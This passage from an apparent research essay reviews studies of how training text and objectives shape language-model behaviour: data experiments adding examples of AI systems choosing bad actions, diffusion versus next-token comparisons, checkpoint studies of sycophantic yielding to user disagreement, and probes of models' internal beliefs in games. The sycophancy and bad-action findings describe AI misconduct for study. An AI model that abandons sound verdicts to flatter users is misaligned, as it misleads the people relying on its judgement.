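The bad examples made the model slightly worse than the ordinary one before post-training but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on examples of bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it. However, random guessing between two options would produce bad actions 50% of the time, so the base model's 51% doesn't show a real preference for them. When the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the base models chose bad actions 67 to 74% of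 the time, and they remained worse than the ordinary model after post-training, at about 45%. The effect of a text therefore depends on when it appears in training and on the training that follows.

The evidence has other limits. The team trained each model only once and applied instruction tuning and preference training together, so their effects cannot be separated. The synthetic documents also described situations very similar to those in the main test. On 1,503 questions the team had written no documents for, the good examples still lowered the base model's rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples made no difference. Finally, the questions concern an AI system's own conduct, and training text may not affect that in the same way as it affects the system's business advice.

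The same design would work for strategy. One model could be trained on additional accounts of firms that prospered by selling cheaply, and another on accounts of firms that prospered with premium products. If the models recommended different strategies after identical post-training, the text would be part of the cause. Each of the pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time, but a method that needed much less also worked. Continuing to train an existing base model on another billion tokens, half of them good examples, lowered its rate of bad choices to 1% before post-training and 15% after.

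### Same text, different objective

To test the second row of the table of predictions, researchers would need to keep the training text the same and replace the next-token loss. One way is to train a diffusion model. During training, the algorithm hides some of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to restore them from the tokens on both sides. To write, the model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right.

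Training a diffusion model instead of a next-token model changes only part of the objective. A diffusion model also has the lowest loss when it reproduces its training text, so an ideal one would recommend the premium product as often as writers do. Comparing the two models therefore tests whether generating text in order matters. It cannot test the wrong-target or missing-feedback arguments, because neither loss measures the consequences of advice. An objective that did measure them could hardly replace pretraining, because a model with random parameters produces gibberish and would almost never receive a reward.

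Several studies have compared diffusion models with next-token models. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made the most closely matched comparison, training small models of both kinds on identical data for the same number of steps. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, tested larger base models on factual questions. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined how often models describe objects that are not in a picture. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had finished models compare pairs of answers, then added misleading cues, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer the second answer.

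| Pair | What the two share | Measure | Diffusion | Next-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experimental models | Data, size, training steps | Unique openings in 1,000 texts | 93.4% | 3.3% |
| LLaDA and Llama 3 (8 billion) | Similar size and design | Attempted factual answers that were wrong | 95.1% | 85.9% |
| Dream and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | Starting parameters | The same | 92.5% | 89.1% |
| Dimple and LLaVA-Next | Training data | Described objects not in the picture | 30.1% | 19.6% |
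| DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 | Network design | Average robustness to nine biases | 87.9% | 87.7% |

The first row is the best evidence here that the next-token objective makes output repetitive. Nagarajan and colleagues also found that diffusion models gave more varied and original answers on their invented wordplay tasks. But the small diffusion model was less fluent, and more varied output isn't always more accurate. If most documents in the training text open in the same few ways, the next-token model's 3.3% could be closer to the percentage for the text itself, which a fair comparison would include.

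The diffusion model invented more facts in all three pairs tested for this. The mathematical limit on unfamiliar facts applies to any system that matches its training text, so we should not expect diffusion to remove such errors. The extra errors may come from less mature training methods, as Guo and Tan suggest. They aren't inevitable, since another diffusion model, Dream-VL, invented the fewest objects in the picture test. The two Gemma models were about equally susceptible to misleading cues, but both had been through post-training, which could have made them more alike.

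None of these comparisons changes only the objective. Dream started from Qwen's parameters, which came from next-token pretraining. LLaDA and Llama learned from different text. Diffusion also combines several changes. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that diffusion models learn well from limited data mainly because training hides some of the tokens, and that next-token models with similar safeguards against memorising could match them. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) describes separating the effects of the objective from those of the network's design and starting parameters as a central challenge.

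Multi-token prediction is a smaller change, and some developers already use it. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek-V3 still invented birthdays, so training a model to predict a few tokens ahead evidently doesn't stop it from inventing facts. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the same change greatly improved path planning. Different failures may respond differently to a new objective, so researchers need to test generic advice and escalation separately.

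A full experiment would pretrain models with every combination of two texts and two objectives, then compare each base model without further training, with preference training and with outcome training. Each combination would need three random seeds to separate real effects from chance, as in the data-swap experiments, for a total of 12 pretraining runs. At the size Tice and colleagues used, these runs would take about 240,000 hours of processor time before any post-training, which a large company could easily afford.

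### Following a model through its training

A cheaper method is to test checkpoints, the intermediate versions that some developers save and publish. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models. Huang and Cai showed each checkpoint a short moral story, such as one in which a person puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. A user then disagreed, and the checkpoint gave a second verdict.

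Some conversations contained a neutral remark instead of a disagreement. This control was essential because one early version of Olmo 3 abandoned the first verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Huang and Cai therefore counted only the additional changes that disagreement caused.

The tendency to yield appeared at different stages of training in different models. In Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, an opposing opinion raised the share of changed verdicts by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. The increase was 59 points soon after the developers introduced text containing instructions. K2-Horizon yielded from its first published checkpoint, while Apertus yielded only slightly until instruction tuning. Across 29 of the models, post-training typically raised or lowered the amount of yielding by 11 points.

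Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers after a bare objection. But they counted only correct answers that the models themselves had given, and models may abandon a verdict more easily if someone else wrote it. They also found that post-training made a model's typical lead for its preferred answer two to twenty times as large. If a checkpoint study counts only changed answers, a model that is more confident in its initial answer can therefore appear to be less swayed by objections.

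Huang and Cai then examined which stories made a model yield most. Base models predicted little of this pattern once the researchers accounted for verdicts that changed without pressure. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for a different model built from the same base. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in one descendant of Llama 3.1, but only from 49% to 60% in another.

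Pretraining thus often produced the tendency to yield, while post-training determined where it was strongest. The exceptions were five versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The base model predicted between 33% and 94% of their patterns, which suggests that instruction and preference training shift a model's weak points more than reinforcement learning alone does.

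Checkpoints show when a behaviour appears, but not what caused it. As Huang and Cai point out, a developer may change the text, the objective and the amount of training at once between two checkpoints. With Olmo 3, researchers could return to the checkpoint just before the instruction text was added and continue training with and without it. If only the model trained with the instruction text began to yield, that text would be the cause.

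### Looking inside models

Bad advice can come from a wrong estimate or from failing to act on a correct one. Suppose low cost would earn the appliance maker $5 million whatever its rival does, while a premium product would earn $8 million if the rival holds its price and $2 million if the rival cuts it. If there is a 70% chance of a cut, the premium product earns an expected

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = $3.8 million

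and low cost is better. A model that recommends the premium product may have underestimated the chance of a cut, or it may have estimated it correctly and ignored it. Its answer alone won't show which.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) distinguishes between these possibilities using three kinds of game, with Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss as players. In one game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed but hidden strategy. The others were a simplified poker and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who does not know a secret word.

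The researchers recorded the numbers inside each model just before it chose an action. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict the hidden fact from those numbers, and tested it on new games. They use "internal belief" to mean only the information that such a probe can recover. They also asked the models the same questions in words.

The internal beliefs were more accurate than the verbal answers in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe. To check whether the probes were working out the answers themselves instead of reading them from the models, the researchers trained the same kind of formula directly on the information in the prompt. It did about as well as the probes at estimating the opponent's strategy, which requires little more than counting moves. On two harder questions, it did no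 better than chance, so the networks must have computed part of the answers.

The models made poor use of this information. In the repeated game, choosing the best response to a model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, partly because of a preference for the action labelled A. Changing the internal belief directly, by adding numbers to the network's activity, moved the models' strategies in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance, but it hardly affected gpt-oss in poker.

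Writing the belief into the prompt had a much larger effect on what the models did, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs, so a prompt can change behaviour without improving judgement.

These results are evidence against the idea that models choose badly only because they lack the relevant information. They are weaker evidence about where in training the fault arises. Sobotka and colleagues also tested base versions of two Qwen3 models and found that internal beliefs were again mostly more accurate than verbal ones, so post-training is probably not the main reason for that gap. They did not test how base models act on their beliefs. A model may also choose its action using other internal information that the probe only partly captures.

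The gap between belief and action was much smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model. Because its internal numbers are not public, the researchers used the beliefs it stated. Acting on those beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. Running both tests on every published checkpoint of an open model would show whether the gap is present from the start and which training stage narrows it.

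### Scoring advice without an answer key

All of these designs need a measure of how good the advice is, and some useful measures don't require knowing the right answer. For example, to measure how generic advice is, researchers could collect recommendations for ten firms, remove the names, and have readers match each recommendation to its firm. If the advice would suit any of the firms, readers would match about one in ten correctly.

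*BASIL* (2025) proposes measuring sycophancy by comparing how far a model's probability estimate moves after a user gives an opinion with how far it should move under Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives a product a 60% chance of success and rates the owner's optimism as twice as likely if the product will succeed as if it will fail. The odds should rise from 3:2 to 3:1, or 75%. If the model's estimate instead jumps to 90%, its own assumptions don't justify the extra 15 points. This test only measures consistency, so a model can pass it and still be wrong if its original 60% was badly mistaken.

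Simulations with known payoffs can measure the quality of the choice itself. The usual score is regret, the expected payoff of the best option minus that of the recommended one. In the example with the rival's price, recommending the premium product has a regret of $1.2 million. Researchers could generate thousands of such firms, make a low-cost strategy the better choice for half of them, and place the relevant facts in ordinary reports. A model that always recommends the same strategy would do badly on half the firms. The scores would depend on the designers' assumptions about markets, just as the rules of some war games favoured escalation. Researchers should therefore test each model on simulations built by several independent teams.

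Researchers can test a model on decisions that firms made in the past, which avoids having to invent a market. The model should receive only documents that existed when the firm decided, and web search must be off. The results of the decision must be later than all of the model's training text, including the text used in post-training. Researchers can then ask the model for the probability of specific consequences, such as a factory closing within two years, and score its forecasts against what happened.

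Scoring the recommendation is harder, because records show what happened only under the option that each firm chose. Counting successes among the firms that did what the model recommends can reward the wrong adviser, as it would for the earlier 100 firms with strong and weak brands, where low cost was the better choice for both. A fairer estimate gives more weight to firms that made an unusual choice for their circumstances:

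value of the advice = (1/N) Σ (success / probability of the firm's choice), summed over firms that chose what the model recommends

Here N is the number of all firms, success counts as 1 or 0, and the probability is the share of similar firms that made the same choice. Among firms with strong brands, 80% chose premium and 20% low cost, and among those with weak brands the shares were reversed. The two simplest advisers then score as follows:

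| Advice to every firm | Simple success rate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 52% | (24/0.8 + 2/0.2)/100 = 40% |
| Low cost | 38% | (7/0.2 + 12/0.8)/100 = 50% |

The weighting corrects the ranking only because the firms in this example differ in nothing but brand strength. If better managers also tended to choose premium products, and nobody had recorded which managers were better, the estimate would still be wrong. Researchers should therefore look for decisions that depended partly on chance, such as whether to build a new factory when a government awarded subsidies by lottery.
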